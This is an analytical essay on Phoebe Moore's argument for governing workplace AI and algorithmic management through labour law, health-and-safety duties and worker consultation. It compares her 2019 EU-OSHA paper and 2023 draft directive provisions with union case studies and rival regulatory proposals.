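# Phoebe Moore's case for governing workplace AI through labour law and worker consultation

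## Who Phoebe Moore is and how the position began, 2016–2018

Phoebe V. Moore holds a chair in management and the futures of work at the University of Essex, and studies how employers use digital tools to measure and manage people. Moore argues that labour law should govern AI at work. Before introducing software that watches, ranks or directs workers, employers should be legally required to assess how it may affect workers' health, consult the workers or their unions, and bargain over how it will run. Moore does not think voluntary principles of responsible AI can replace these legal duties. In later texts, Moore adds that workers should have the right to refuse monitoring or management by AI, not just the right to be told about it. Moore developed this position over about ten years, and wrote very little about law in the earliest texts.

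Moore came to the subject from political economy. Her early books were on labour struggle in South Korea (2007) and employability (2010). By August 2017, according to the biography in her *Quantified Workers in Precarity* (2017), she was a senior lecturer at Middlesex University in London and had held a British Academy/Leverhulme grant to study self-tracking devices in companies. She had also begun to work with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards together. She later held posts at Leicester and then Essex, and was commissioned to write a discussion paper for the ILO (2018), a paper on AI for the EU's safety agency, EU-OSHA (2019), and a study of digital surveillance at work for the European Parliament (2020).

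### One warehouse, and the terms for it

Suppose a warehouse picker, who fetches goods from the shelves, wears an armband that displays the next item and counts down the seconds allowed for it. Software sets the time limit from past picking times, logs every delay, and sends a supervisor the names of the slowest workers each Friday. This is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to make or support decisions about workers, such as hiring, task allocation, monitoring, appraisal and dismissal.

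Lifting at that speed can injure the picker's back, and months of rushing and dreading Friday's list can also make the picker ill. Safety specialists call the second danger a psychosocial risk, meaning a risk to mental or social well-being that comes from how work is organised. Occupational safety and health (OSH) law requires employers to assess and prevent both risks. In the EU, this law is based on the OSH Framework Directive of 1989.

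Workers can have more or less say over the armband. Under a duty of consultation, the employer must hear workers or their representatives before deciding, but may then do as it planned. Co-determination gives workers more power. German works councils, for example, decide certain matters jointly with the employer. In collective bargaining, a union and an employer negotiate an agreement on pay or conditions, which might cap the picking rate. Social dialogue is a loose term for all of these, covering any negotiation, consultation or exchange of information among employers, workers' representatives and, often, governments.

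One way to govern the armband is for the retailer to adopt ethics principles, such as a public promise that its AI will be fair and transparent. Such a promise is quick and easy to make, but the retailer also decides what it means, and a picker who thinks the pace is unfair has nowhere to take the complaint.

Lawmakers can instead write product rules, which make the supplier test and document the system before selling it. The EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on AI for listed employment uses, largely follows this model. Product rules can catch defects that no picker could find, such as an error in how the software times people. They are weaker against harm that depends on how an employer uses the system. For example, the warehouse manager sets the target for workers wearing the armband, which might be tolerable at 80 items an hour and punishing at 140.

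Labour law combined with bargaining addresses that number directly, because it binds the employer who sets it. Its weak point is enforcement, since a duty to consult has little effect where no inspector comes and no union exists. Moore's early work gives reasons to take this problem seriously.

### Measurement before law

Moore's position grew out of a theory of measurement. In *The quantified self*, which reached print in December 2016, Moore and Robinson (2015) examined what happens when employers ask workers to track their own output and health with wearable devices. They argue that self-tracking at work presupposes Cartesian dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate, with the mind in charge. The worker's mind reads the figures and disciplines the body.

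Insecurity also leads workers to oversee themselves. Because they compete hard for jobs and worry that robots or other people will replace them, they have "internalised the imperative to perform". Moore and Robinson call the result a heightened Taylorism, after Frederick Taylor, the engineer whose "scientific management" broke work into measured movements and gave the planning of it to managers. A wearable takes such measurements from the worker's own wrist.

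In *On work and machines*, Moore (2018) set out the economic basis for her position. She starts from Marx's point that an employer buys labour power, the capacity to work, and profits by getting as much actual work out of it as possible. Harry Braverman argued in the 1970s that machines helped managers take skill and knowledge away from workers. Moore extends this argument to what she calls unseen labour, meaning moods, attitudes and the effort of staying adaptable. Employers can now measure some of it with sensors. "Agile" management, a style popularised by software developers that emphasises constant adaptation, makes workers responsible for coping with change. Moore observes that companies offer wellness programmes to build resilience but make no attempt to improve working conditions.

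The critique already touched on health. Moore and Piwek (2017), in *Regulating Wellbeing in the Brave New Quantified Workplace*, report that Britain had 440,000 cases of work-related stress, depression or anxiety in 2014/15, which led to 9.9 million lost working days. The main recorded causes were workload, tight deadlines, too much responsibility and too little support from managers. A step counter changes none of these, and it may even help a manager treat stress as the employee's own problem. Such devices also have uses other than wellness. The same article cites a report that wearable badges in Tesco warehouses cut the need for full-time staff by 18%.

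BP America reported that more than 90% of its employees had joined a voluntary step-tracking scheme, and that morale and health had improved. Moore and Piwek distrust such reports, which they say come largely from enthusiasts and vendors. They also point out that anyone who opts out of a wellness scheme risks seeming not to want to be well, so a high take-up rate could reflect either enthusiasm or pressure. But they concede that critics had no firmer evidence of harm, since in 2017 the scientific literature contained nothing on how these devices affected employees at work.

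### A year of FitBits in one company

Moore was already gathering some evidence. A company in the Netherlands gave employees FitBits, which are wearable activity trackers, and RescueTime, a program that logs how people spend their time at the computer. In *Quantified Precarity*, Moore reports interviewing participants periodically over a year. The results went into Moore's book *The Quantified Self in Precarity* (2018), which came out in 2017 with a 2018 copyright date. "Precarity" here means insecurity of work and income.

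The company ran the experiment, and Moore joined it as lead social scientist. Her article *Tracking Affective Labour for Agility in the Quantified Workplace* lists stress, subjective productivity and well-being as the feelings the project recorded. Moore and Piwek describe the scheme as a wellness initiative, while the later article places it within a process of corporate change. Both descriptions can be true, which is uncomfortable because a device that staff accept for their health can also show management how they are coping with a reorganisation.

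Moore's summary of the book does not give the number of participants. A later chapter, *E(a)ffective Precarity, Control and Resistance in the Digitalised Workplace* (2019), draws on interviews with "several" of them, all full-time creative workers.

The clearest finding is that many participants resisted taking part. The notes to a podcast interview with Moore, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Episode 29 Moore on Quantified Worker* (2017), list a high drop-out rate among the topics, alongside the question of whether self-tracking at work can ever be truly voluntary. The national data-protection authority raised a similar doubt when it asked the company's data analyst whether the relationship between employee and employer is ever actually consensual.

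The study of one Dutch company shows that employees can still refuse a tracking scheme with friendly aims and nominally free participation, and it can suggest why. A manager looking only at sign-up figures would miss that refusal. New Books Network, in *Phoebe Moore, "The Quantified Self in Precarity"*, says that Moore "demonstrates" how quantification leads to high staff turnover, stress and anxiety, but the study is not enough to support that claim. The tracking coincided with corporate change, and either could have caused stress. It is also unclear why people dropped out, since some may have found the tracking intrusive and others may have got bored or stopped charging the device. The book's other material, including interviews with committed self-trackers, doesn't isolate a cause either.

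The drop-outs are evidence against Moore's own earlier theory, because workers who had internalised the imperative to perform should have kept their FitBits on. Moore's 2018 essay cites a dispute on this point among scholars of call centres. Sue Fernie and David Metcalf had argued that call-centre workers absorbed the pressure to perform and did not recognise their own exploitation. Peter Bain and Phil Taylor replied that surveillance was real but that workers did not necessarily internalise it, and that such accounts tended to ignore unions and resistance. The Dutch study fits Bain and Taylor's view better. This matters for governance because consultation is only worth having if workers can see what a system does to them and object, and people who had fully absorbed the employer's targets would have little to contribute.

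Reviews of the book followed in 2018. In an extract on the publisher's page for the book, David Beer calls it "urgent and unflinching", with the mild reservation that much remains to explore. Publishers choose their extracts, so the mildness is weak evidence of his overall view. The abstract of *Affective (re)capture* (Brewis, 2018) describes the book as combining research on quantification and precarity with Moore's own fieldwork, and contains no criticism. Shibata (2018), in *The quantified self in precarity*, reviewed the book together with *Metric Power*, Beer's own study of measurement.

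### From measurement to harm

In the 2017 announcement, Moore wrote that quantifying work brought new possibilities for stress and for symptoms of "psychosocial violence". The ILO commission led Moore to make this the subject of a 40-page discussion paper, *The threat of physical and psychosocial violence and harassment in digitalized work* (2018), which library cataloguers filed under occupational safety and health. Its premise is that digitalisation changes how, how much, where and under what conditions people work. According to the Future of Work Hub's summary, *The threat of physical and psychosocial violence and harassment in digitalised work*, Moore considered emerging evidence that people face a growing range of risks. Moore urged caution in introducing digital management and warned against new hierarchies that put profit before people.

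Treating the countdown as a safety and health problem gives the picker a complaint that an inspector can act on. In the critique of measurement, the wrong is that the employer extracts value from the picker's haste and composure, but employers may lawfully extract value from labour. They already have a legal duty to prevent foreseeable injuries, so the picker can complain about the countdown without a theory of capitalism. This complaint requires more evidence, however, because someone has to show that the countdown is likely to make people ill, and Moore and Piwek had just conceded how little anyone had shown.

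The ILO's members took up the general idea in 2019, when they adopted the Violence and Harassment Convention (No. 190), though it would be a stretch to credit Moore's paper for it. According to the ILO's *Safe and healthy working environments free from violence and harassment* (2023), they acknowledged violence and harassment as a major threat to workers' safety and health by adopting it. The convention covers unacceptable conduct and practices, and threats of them, that are intended to cause harm, cause it or are likely to cause it, including psychological harm. A warehouse manager could therefore run a practice that falls under the definition without meaning the pickers any harm.

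However, an employer could easily dispute that its conduct was "unacceptable". A demanding target is not obviously harassment, and "violence" describes a shouting foreman more naturally than a number on a screen. Psychosocial risk is a more modest concept and probably a more useful one for the armband, because it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong.

### Refusal came before regulation

The early texts are brief on remedies. Moore and Piwek complained that legal responses to corporate data collection had been very slow. The responses were also narrow. Their main example was a rule on workplace wellness programmes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed in 2015. It would have treated a worker's heart rate over time as medical information, covered by the confidentiality requirements of disability law, but not a daily step count. This distinction between types of data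 would do nothing for a picker whose employer records only items per hour. Yet Moore and Piwek proposed no law of their own. They called for research, and even noted that regulation might hinder innovation in work design.

*On work and machines* proposes a more definite remedy, which is solidarity. Moore writes that workers can resist quantification by refusing to track their activity, or by organising across platforms to "hack" the tracking. She takes as models the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain's campaigns among University of London cleaners and Deliveroo riders, many of them low-paid migrants. The paper mentions legislation in only one clause, about union initiatives to protect privacy against intrusive monitoring. Moore complains that the mainstream unions' campaigns on insecure contracts have often concentrated on policy and neglected workplaces.

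Moore put worker solidarity first and law second, at least in what she wrote for readers on the left. She made her safety argument for the ILO in the same year, alongside the case for solidarity.

Moore concedes in the essay that the firms most reliant on zero-hours and temporary contracts are very often the ones that do not recognise unions, and that their staff often leave too quickly to organise. A picker with a union behind them can realistically refuse to wear the armband, but an agency worker on a week's contract who refused would probably lose the job. Legal duties that bind an employer whether or not a union is present would help that worker, provided someone enforces them, but Moore does not draw that conclusion in the essay.

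## The 2019 paper for the EU's safety agency: AI as a workplace health risk

EU-OSHA studies and advises on workplace risks, but it cannot make law or inspect workplaces. An employer could accept Moore's discussion paper for the agency, *OSH and the future of work*, without sharing any of her earlier critique of measurement. Moore (2019) points out that governments had published many forecasts of AI's benefits for productivity but had said little about its effects on workers' safety and health.

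Moore worked from published sources and her own interviews, mostly carried out in September and October 2018. The nine people she cites include officials of the German union IG Metall, a specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. None was a manager running one of the systems. Moore concedes at the end that there was "only nascent evidence" of risks and benefits. She is less careful earlier in the paper, where she writes that research had "already" shown stress, discrimination and work intensification to be risks of digitalised work, citing her own writings. The concession is more accurate, because the paper's cases mostly explain how harm could come about.

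### How a tool might make someone ill

"People analytics" means using large amounts of data to inform decisions about staff. Employers can collect keystrokes, emails, locations and even tone of voice, and software searches them for patterns that predict who will perform well or who is about to leave. Moore sees possible benefits, since the patterns may reveal a health problem or low morale across an organisation, and workers with access to their own data can learn from it. But workers without access know that a score affects their appraisal and can't check or challenge it, which is stressful. If they suspect that management will use the scores to choose whom to lay off, they may start overworking.

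This account of how the picker's Friday list could do damage is believable, but it rests mainly on testimony. For example, IG Metall officials told Moore that stress tended to rise when companies brought in technology without enough training or dialogue.

Moore also counts discrimination as a health and safety risk. More than 600 companies were using HireVue, which films job interviews and assesses what candidates say and how they look while saying it. If past managers preferred white men, a model trained on their choices may score similar faces higher. That would be a serious wrong, but safety law is an awkward remedy because it protects an employer's workers, and a rejected applicant isn't one of them.

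Collaborative robots, or cobots, work next to people, so some of their dangers are physical. Moore cites the Dutch research organisation TNO on collisions, which are harder to prevent when machine learning makes a robot's movements unpredictable. A cobot can relieve people of dull, repetitive work, but it adds to the strain if they have to keep up with its pace.

Her most concrete example of a benefit comes from a chemicals company that makes optical parts. An inspector there used to sit still for hours at a time, searching images of tiny chips for mistakes. AI now does the whole task, so it isn't really a cobot, and the change has ended the eye strain and musculoskeletal disorders that went with the work. Moore doesn't say what became of the inspector. Elsewhere in the paper she lists fear of losing one's job as a psychosocial risk, so the example may illustrate a risk as well as a benefit.

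On gig platforms, which hand out work job by job through an app, customer ratings and the number of jobs accepted affect how much work a person gets, and Uber can deactivate drivers whose figures are too low. The ratings are not adjusted for illness, children or weather. Moore argues that people therefore take on more work than is healthy. O'Neil told her of watching Deliveroo riders speed past in the rain. Moore lists flexible hours and identity checks among the benefits. Her example of such checks is the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, which used facial recognition to verify its drivers, but a man who had logged in as his father killed a passenger.

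Gig work has the most obvious dangers of the three cases, but it is also the case least related to AI. A rider paid per delivery, with no sick pay, would hurry even if a human dispatcher assigned the orders. Consultation is also hardest to arrange in gig work, because a platform that registers its riders as self-employed can deny that it has any workers to consult.

### Where the risk comes from

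Moore concludes that the risks to workers' safety and health come from how AI is implemented, not from the technology itself. EU-OSHA's page for the paper, *OSH and the Future of Work*, also emphasises whether implementation is poor or good. This view suits safety law well, because the law can hold an employer responsible for a choice such as the armband's target.

But the division isn't as clean as Moore makes it. An employer who buys a biased hiring model or an unpredictable robot did not create the defect, and may have no way to find it. Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024) also describe a problem with the remedy in *Worker participation and representation*, a later report for EU-OSHA. Many of these systems are opaque, and workers' representatives can't easily negotiate over a calculation they can't inspect, so the technology can weaken the people who are supposed to make sure employers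 implement it well.

Moore recommends that employers choose assistive AI, which helps people with their work, over "universal" AI meant to match human abilities in general. They should train workers at every stage and consult them whenever a new technology is introduced. Safety departments and authorities should keep checking the systems, and a human should remain in command.

The first of these holds up less well now that employers use general-purpose models as assistants. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, describe a provisional agreement at the German insurer Provinzial. It lets service staff use a version of ChatGPT to make their work easier but bars the company from using it to "dismantle employment". The tool's assistive role there depends on the agreement.

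The OSH Framework Directive of 1989 requires employers to consult workers or their representatives when planning and introducing new technologies, as Doellgast and colleagues note. In her review of existing rules, Moore names the directives on machinery, radio equipment and product safety but omits this one. Her central recommendation, worker consultation, had therefore been a legal duty for thirty years, and she doesn't consider why so many employers had not complied.

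Moore takes the phrase "human in command" from the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano. She reports that the ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work also used it in 2019, but she doesn't define it. Doellgast and colleagues take it to mean that human decision-makers oversee how an employer adopts and uses algorithmic tools. That requires more than having a supervisor approve the software's decisions one at a time, but it doesn't specify which humans should be in command. The manager who sets the armband at 140 is a human in command, so the principle helps the pickers only if they have some power over the manager.

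### Companies, standards and who gets a seat

The paper criticises corporate self-regulation only mildly. Moore discusses a 2018 report by the World Economic Forum, whose members are mostly large companies, on five ways machine learning can lead to discrimination, such as choosing the wrong model or leaving humans out. She does not object to the Forum's call for "more active self-governance by private companies". She says this is in line with ILO guidance for multinational companies, and calls the Forum's report and the ILO's "vital for steering the course". In her conclusion, however, she quotes a letter to investors in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin asked whether AI tools were fair and safe, and replies that such ethical questions "must be discussed beyond the corporate sphere".

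The two positions are compatible, since companies can govern themselves while others discuss what they do, but discussion alone is not binding. Moore later criticised voluntary instruments much more strongly. The difference may partly reflect who commissioned the paper, because EU-OSHA's board includes employers as well as unions and governments.

Moore is firmer about who should write technical standards. She discussed this in *Questioning occupational safety and health in the age of AI*, an article for KAN, a German commission on safety and health in standardisation. The article reports that a committee of the International Organization for Standardization had been working since 2018 on a standard for workplace dashboards, the screens on which managers follow figures about their staff. The standard was to cover what data employers gather from workers and how they display it. Makers of dashboard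 software were active in the committee, and Moore wanted practitioners, unions and employers' organisations to take part as well.

This proposal would give workers a say at the design stage, which consultation in the warehouse can't do, because designers decide what a dashboard will count long before a retailer asks its pickers about it. The proposal is in some tension with Moore's earlier work. She had criticised employers for turning moods and effort into numbers, but now she accepted that data "must be standardisable" and asked that workers be represented when it was standardised.

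### What happens when workers have a say

Researchers have since found somewhat better evidence that intensive monitoring is associated with ill health. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, cites his own 2024 survey of 1,273 American workers. Those under more intense automated monitoring were more likely to feel they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, and to report anxiety and injuries. The survey can't show that monitoring caused these problems, since employers may monitor dangerous jobs more closely.

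There is less evidence of benefits. Molina and colleagues found research suggesting that software can improve how employers distribute tasks, or help prevent burnout by scheduling breaks and adjusting workloads. They say this needs more study and warn that managers could use the same data to judge performance.

Boliden, a Swedish mining company, has dealt with that problem in a way that illustrates Moore's point about implementation well. Its wifi system can locate workers, but under a local agreement each worker has an anonymous number. The company can put a name to the number only in an emergency, after a union representative enters a password. The system can therefore help in a rescue without being used to time workers' breaks.

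The Boliden agreement is one of the cases Doellgast and colleagues collected for the ILO from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa. Between August 2024 and January 2025 they held 19 interviews and seven email exchanges, mostly with workers' representatives, and drew on documents and earlier research for the rest.

Deutsche Telekom has some of the most detailed rules. Management must consult the works council before buying new technology, and a joint committee decides whether the technology requires formal negotiation. The company may gather performance data only for groups of at least five employees. Employees can look at their own figures, but team leaders may not ask to see them.

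Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas had always chosen the order in which they cleaned rooms, until an employer introduced a phone app that chose it for them. Their union, which had won the right to bargain over new technology in 2018, requested the app's data. A member's son wrote a program to search the data for days when someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed, and within a couple of months the union had found hundreds. The housekeepers also mapped the zigzag routes the app had sent them on and showed the maps to its developers. The employer agreed to let them choose the order again.

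The case of a German logistics company that was automating storage and picking is closer to the picker's situation. Its works council won agreements that stopped management from using the new software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. But the researchers who studied the company found no continuing worker involvement in how the system ran, which they attributed to how little the workers' side could know about it. Moore's advice to consult "at all points" seems hardest to follow once a system is running.

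In all these successes, the workers had more than a right to be consulted. German works councils have co-determination rights over technology that monitors performance, and the Las Vegas union's members were willing to strike over technology. The cases support bargaining and co-determination much better than they support consultation alone, which is all Moore asked for in 2019.

These cases are also biased towards success, because Doellgast and colleagues found them through conferences and recommendations, which tend to turn up agreements that people are proud of. They also don't compare them with similar workplaces that had no agreement. Works councillors at Deutsche Telekom and IBM felt that health and safety had improved, but they had a stake in the agreements. In a 2023 survey of 385 managers and 224 works councillors in Germany, about half described cooperative relations over AI and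 the rest described conflict.

A survey avoids the problem of hand-picked cases. Hertel-Fernandez had the polling company YouGov question 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. Of these, 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance, and 42% did not know. The most common clause, which 23% reported, required the employer to tell workers before introducing a tool.

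Members who reported a clause agreed more strongly that they understood the tools and had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. On a five-point scale, the gaps were 0.76 points for understanding and 1.03 for input. They shrank to 0.55 and 0.75 when Hertel-Fernandez controlled for demographics, sector and union.

Those are sizeable gaps, but he is clear that they don't show cause and effect. Members who take an interest in their union probably know more about both their contract and the technology, which would produce the same pattern. The survey also relies on what members believe is in their contracts, and it did not test whether the clauses made anyone healthier. Supporters of bargaining should worry that clauses limiting the data an employer may collect, which ought to be among the most protective, had no apparent connection with members' sense of influence. About a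 quarter of members said they understood the tools but had no say over them.

### Workplaces with no union

Most American workers have no contract of this kind. Nearly 90% of the workforce, or about 130 million people, lack union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI clauses, but it bargains for a small and unusually articulate group. Hertel-Fernandez compared nine industries and found that, if anything, union members reported fewer such clauses where workers reported more automated management. He concludes that governments should regulate directly where unions are weak.

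Europe has the same gap, particularly in small firms. According to Molina and colleagues, these firms often have no workers' representatives, so the employer can introduce a system alone and staff may be afraid to complain. The employer can consult staff individually, but that does not remove the fear.

A right to information is not enough either if workers have no representatives to receive it. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement in 2021 that requires it to give workers' representatives information about the algorithm that organises deliveries. The company had no representatives at the time, so national union federations signed in their place. When Molina and colleagues wrote in 2024, the riders were still electing representatives to receive the information.

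For people in this position, Moore's recommendation about safety authorities is the most useful, because inspectors can act without a union. But she gives it half a sentence, and doesn't say what an inspector should look for in software or whether the inspector could order an employer to switch it off.

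## The 2023 draft provisions for an EU law on algorithmic management

In 2019 Moore recommended that employers consult workers and that safety authorities keep checking AI systems, but she did not work out a law that would require either. Four years later, she drafted five provisions for an EU directive with a researcher from the European Trade Union Institute and a visiting fellow at Essex. A directive is a type of law that each member state must write into its own legislation. The provisions appear in *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers* (Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue, 2023), published in a special issue of the *European Labour Law Journal* on whether the EU needed a directive on algorithmic management. The three think it does, because they believe existing rules focus on how makers design a technology and miss much of what happens once managers use it.

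### Risks that appear in use

Cefaliello and colleagues begin their argument with psychosocial harm. Besides the stress, discrimination and overwork that Moore had described in 2019, they discuss threats to the "psychological contract", meaning what workers and employers expect of each other beyond the written terms. They cite five online experiments by Maria Tomprou and Min Kyung Lee, in which people trusted the employment relationship less when algorithms had more decision-making power. The experiments measured trust, and Cefaliello and colleagues only infer that losing it may contribute to stress and anxiety.

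Another risk is "function creep", where an employer collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. Boliden's password rule guards against this. The list also includes "moral deskilling", where people in fields such as healthcare and education lose practice in ethical judgement because machines take over the decisions. This may well be bad for patients and pupils, but it fits awkwardly in a list of dangers to workers' own health.

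Safety by design means finding and removing a product's risks before anyone uses it. It works well for cars because makers can learn a good deal about road crashes from crash tests. Cefaliello and colleagues think management software is different. Employers can configure it in many ways, so its effects depend on settings the maker may never see. If the software also keeps learning from data, it may respond differently to the same inputs next month, even if nobody modifies it.

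They accept that makers should assess risks during design, but want employers to keep assessing them afterwards. They borrow the idea of "design for responsibility" from Ibo van de Poel and Zoë Robaey, in which users learn about a technology's hazards while using it and have some power to adjust it, so they share responsibility for safety with the designers. In a workplace, that would mean telling workers what a system does and giving them a way to change how the employer uses it.

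The article relies too heavily on unpredictability. If software sets a picking target from recent picking times, its designer can easily foresee that the target may creep upwards as people hurry to meet it, and could build in a cap. But the designer doesn't know what pace is safe in a particular warehouse, and has little reason to find out if the customer is paying for speed. This version of the argument also covers simple software that doesn't learn.

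### What the existing rules leave out

Cefaliello and colleagues identify four gaps in the rules then in force or under negotiation. The draft Platform Work Directive dealt explicitly with algorithmic management and psychosocial risks, but only for people who work through digital platforms. The OSH Framework Directive covers employers generally but doesn't mention algorithmic management. The draft AI Act was broad and covered algorithmic management systems, but its drafters did not design it for a relationship in which one side has power over the other. The authors consider none of these instruments adequate for risks that emerge while a system is running.

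They overstate this last gap, which they call the most crucial. Their own article quotes a clause of the draft Platform Work Directive that requires platforms to evaluate their systems "regularly". To show that safety law applies only at single moments, they cite duties that arise when an employer selects or modifies software, but these duties come from a separate directive on display screens. The Framework Directive itself requires employers to adjust their preventive measures as circumstances change. The article's narrower complaint, that workers' representatives have no legal mechanism for triggering a new risk assessment, is more convincing.

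Voluntary instruments nominally fill some of these gaps. In 2020 the main European employers' associations and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed a Framework Agreement on Digitalisation. It commits them to transparent AI with human oversight, and to letting workers contest a system's decisions or ask for a human to intervene. ISO 45003, an international standard on managing psychosocial risks, mentions machine-set work pace and the misuse of digital surveillance.

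Cefaliello and colleagues find these texts useful and suggest combining such standards with the binding directives, but they object that an employer can disregard a voluntary text without breaking the law. The article gives no figures on how many employers follow the agreement or the standard.

### The five provisions

The draft would apply to all employers that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. In plain words, it contains the following duties and rights:

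1. Employers must regularly evaluate how these systems affect working conditions. They must also assess the health risks whenever they introduce a system or take steps to change one in a way likely to affect those risks significantly.
2. Employers must take preventive measures against accidents, psychosocial risks and ergonomic risks, and set up internal and external channels for reporting them. They may not use a system in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health.
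3. Employers must consult workers or their representatives when planning and introducing a system.
4. Workers and their representatives may appeal to the safety authority. They may also report a risk to the employer at any time, and if the reports indicate a significant one, the employer must assess the system again and consult on it.
5. The people who oversee a system must have the competence, training and authority to do so. Employers may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding it.

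Much of this wording comes from the draft Platform Work Directive, with "the employer" in place of "digital labour platforms". This was sensible because EU institutions were already negotiating over the language. The right of appeal comes from the Framework Directive. The most valuable addition is the new assessment that workers can trigger by reporting a risk. If workers have no representatives, the employer must consult them directly, which would at least give people in small firms a procedure to use.

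The authors want a separate directive on psychosocial risks in addition to the five provisions, because an overbearing manager can cause the same stress without any software.

### A target that rises by itself

Suppose a retailer introduces the picker's armband with a target of 100 items an hour. It assesses the risks, consults the pickers and finds the pace tolerable. The software recalculates the target each week from recent picking times. The pickers hurry to stay off Friday's list, so their times improve. After four months the target has reached 115, although the retailer has not installed an update or changed a setting. Each picker now has about 31 seconds per item, down from 36, and has to fetch 120 more items in an eight-hour shift.

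The Framework Directive still gives the employer a general duty to prevent harm from the faster pace, and the pickers can appeal to the safety authority if they think the employer's measures are inadequate. But the directive's duty to consult workers on technology applies when the employer plans and introduces it, and the armband is already in use. Workers must also report any serious and immediate danger, but losing five seconds per item would rarely count as one. If the employer does nothing, the pickers' representatives can't make it reassess the armband.

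The draft would improve their position, but only partly. The employer would have to evaluate the armband regularly, though the text sets no interval. The separate duty to assess health risks arises only when an employer "takes steps" to change a system, and this employer has taken none. The draft therefore doesn't automatically require a health assessment when a system's effects change without anyone modifying it, which is the situation its authors complain about.

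The pickers' reports would make up for much of this. If they reported exhaustion and back pain, and the reports indicated a significant risk, the employer would have to assess the armband as it now operates and consult the pickers about it. A trained overseer could also set the target back to 100 without fear of dismissal.

The pickers still get no veto, so their employer could keep the target at 115. The pickers could then appeal to the authority or argue that the target puts undue pressure on them, but the draft doesn't define undue pressure. Elsewhere in the article, the authors call for "co-governance", a term they use for consultation, co-design or co-determination, but their legal text provides only for consultation.

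Moore asked for more than the draft provisions in *Making Algorithmic Management safe for workers*, a July 2023 paper on British law for the Institute for the Future of Work. She recommends that employers "come to agreements with worker representatives" before introducing a system. She also wants workers to have meaningful options to opt out of any technology used at work, an early form of her right to refuse.

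### Proof, inspectors and the employers' objection

Moore acknowledges in the July article that psychosocial stress takes longer to show physically and is difficult to assess. A picker who sleeps badly after the target rises may also be working nights or worrying about a contract about to end. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain and exhaustion. Such an association can justify a precaution, but it can't establish what made a particular picker ill.

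This problem is less serious for prevention than for compensation. Someone suing for damages normally has to show what caused the illness, but to report a system under the draft, a worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe it is a potential risk. The employer could then compare injuries, absences and errors before and after the target rose. But if the employer and the pickers interpreted the figures differently, someone would have to decide how much pressure is undue.

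Complaints would probably go to a labour inspector. The authors write that inspectorates "seem to be" the responsible authority, but their draft doesn't cover inspectors' numbers, training or access to software. An inspector would need to find out how the armband calculates its target and how the pace affects people. By making it easier to complain, the draft would also give inspectors more work, and an appeal that takes a year wouldn't help an agency worker on a three-month contract.

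Employers' organisations argue that a new law is unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025) describes the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and existing labour law as a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for AI in employment. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, sees no current need for additional AI-specific labour rules in its paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Both were opposing a report before the European Parliament, not Moore's draft, but they defend the general position that she and her co-authors had disputed two years earlier.

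Some evidence supports the employers' side. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 67% of American firms used software to sanction workers, against 4% in Europe. If Stan is right that the law explains the gap, existing European rules already prevent much of this use. But the 4% covers only sanctions, and an employer can set a punishing pace without them. Stan also notes that most of these tools are not AI, so the AI Act may not cover them.

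Cefaliello and colleagues had answered this in advance, arguing that the broad laws are not specific enough and that the one specific law is too narrow. Aloisi and De Stefano make a similar point about the laws as adopted, noting that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets.

Both sides are partly right about the armband. The employer's general duty already covers a target of 115, so the draft would add less to the employer's basic obligations than the talk of gaps suggests. It would mainly give workers ways to enforce those obligations. An employer that already reassesses its systems and listens to complaints would have little new to do apart from paperwork.

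BusinessEurope, which signed the 2020 agreement for employers, warns that EU measures could undermine social dialogue or harm competitiveness through excessive regulation (Pape, 2026, *Towards a quality jobs act*). Detailed rules could leave less for unions and employers to settle between themselves. This criticism mostly does not apply to the 2023 draft, because it sets no picking rate and leaves the two sides to discuss one.

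### The Oxford blueprint

A group led by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, published a broader blueprint in the same journal issue. The two proposals are only partly rivals, since Cefaliello and colleagues offered their provisions as an addition to the directive the blueprint outlines. The blueprint deals mainly with lost privacy, the information employers hold over workers, and managers' loss of control over decisions, and less with illness.

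The draft's eight options include bans on monitoring workers off duty, in bathrooms or during conversations with their representatives, and on leaving dismissal decisions to software. Employers could use algorithmic management only where it was proportionate and was strictly necessary for the employment contract, necessary to comply with the law, or needed to protect someone's vital interests. Workers would also get notice of the systems, explanations of decisions and human review. Their representatives would have to take part in an annual impact assessment, which the employer would publish.

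The necessity test might help the picker more than anything in Moore's draft. Pickers can fetch goods without a countdown, so the retailer might struggle to show that the armband was strictly necessary, and the picker would not have to show any risk to health. The test could also rule out scheduling software that staff like but the employer could manage without. The blueprint's right to accurate decisions would help less, because the software may have calculated the target of 115 correctly, and an accurate target can still wear people out.

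The blueprint is also stronger on consultation. Its duty to consult covers any change in a system that affects working conditions, which arguably includes a target that rises automatically. Where national law gives workers co-determination, the blueprint would explicitly extend that right to algorithmic management. Moore's draft is stronger once people start to feel ill, because their reports can trigger an assessment immediately, whereas under the blueprint they might have to wait for the annual assessment.

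In 2026 Adams-Prassl restated the eight options in *Regulating AI at Work*. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive had both become law by then, but he still finds that the AI Act is product safety legislation with no meaningful rights for individuals, and that the directive leaves out traditional workers. He also gives existing laws as examples. New South Wales already bans employers from surveilling staff in changing rooms and bathrooms, so at least some of the proposed bans have been workable elsewhere.

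### Parliament's request and the Commission's response

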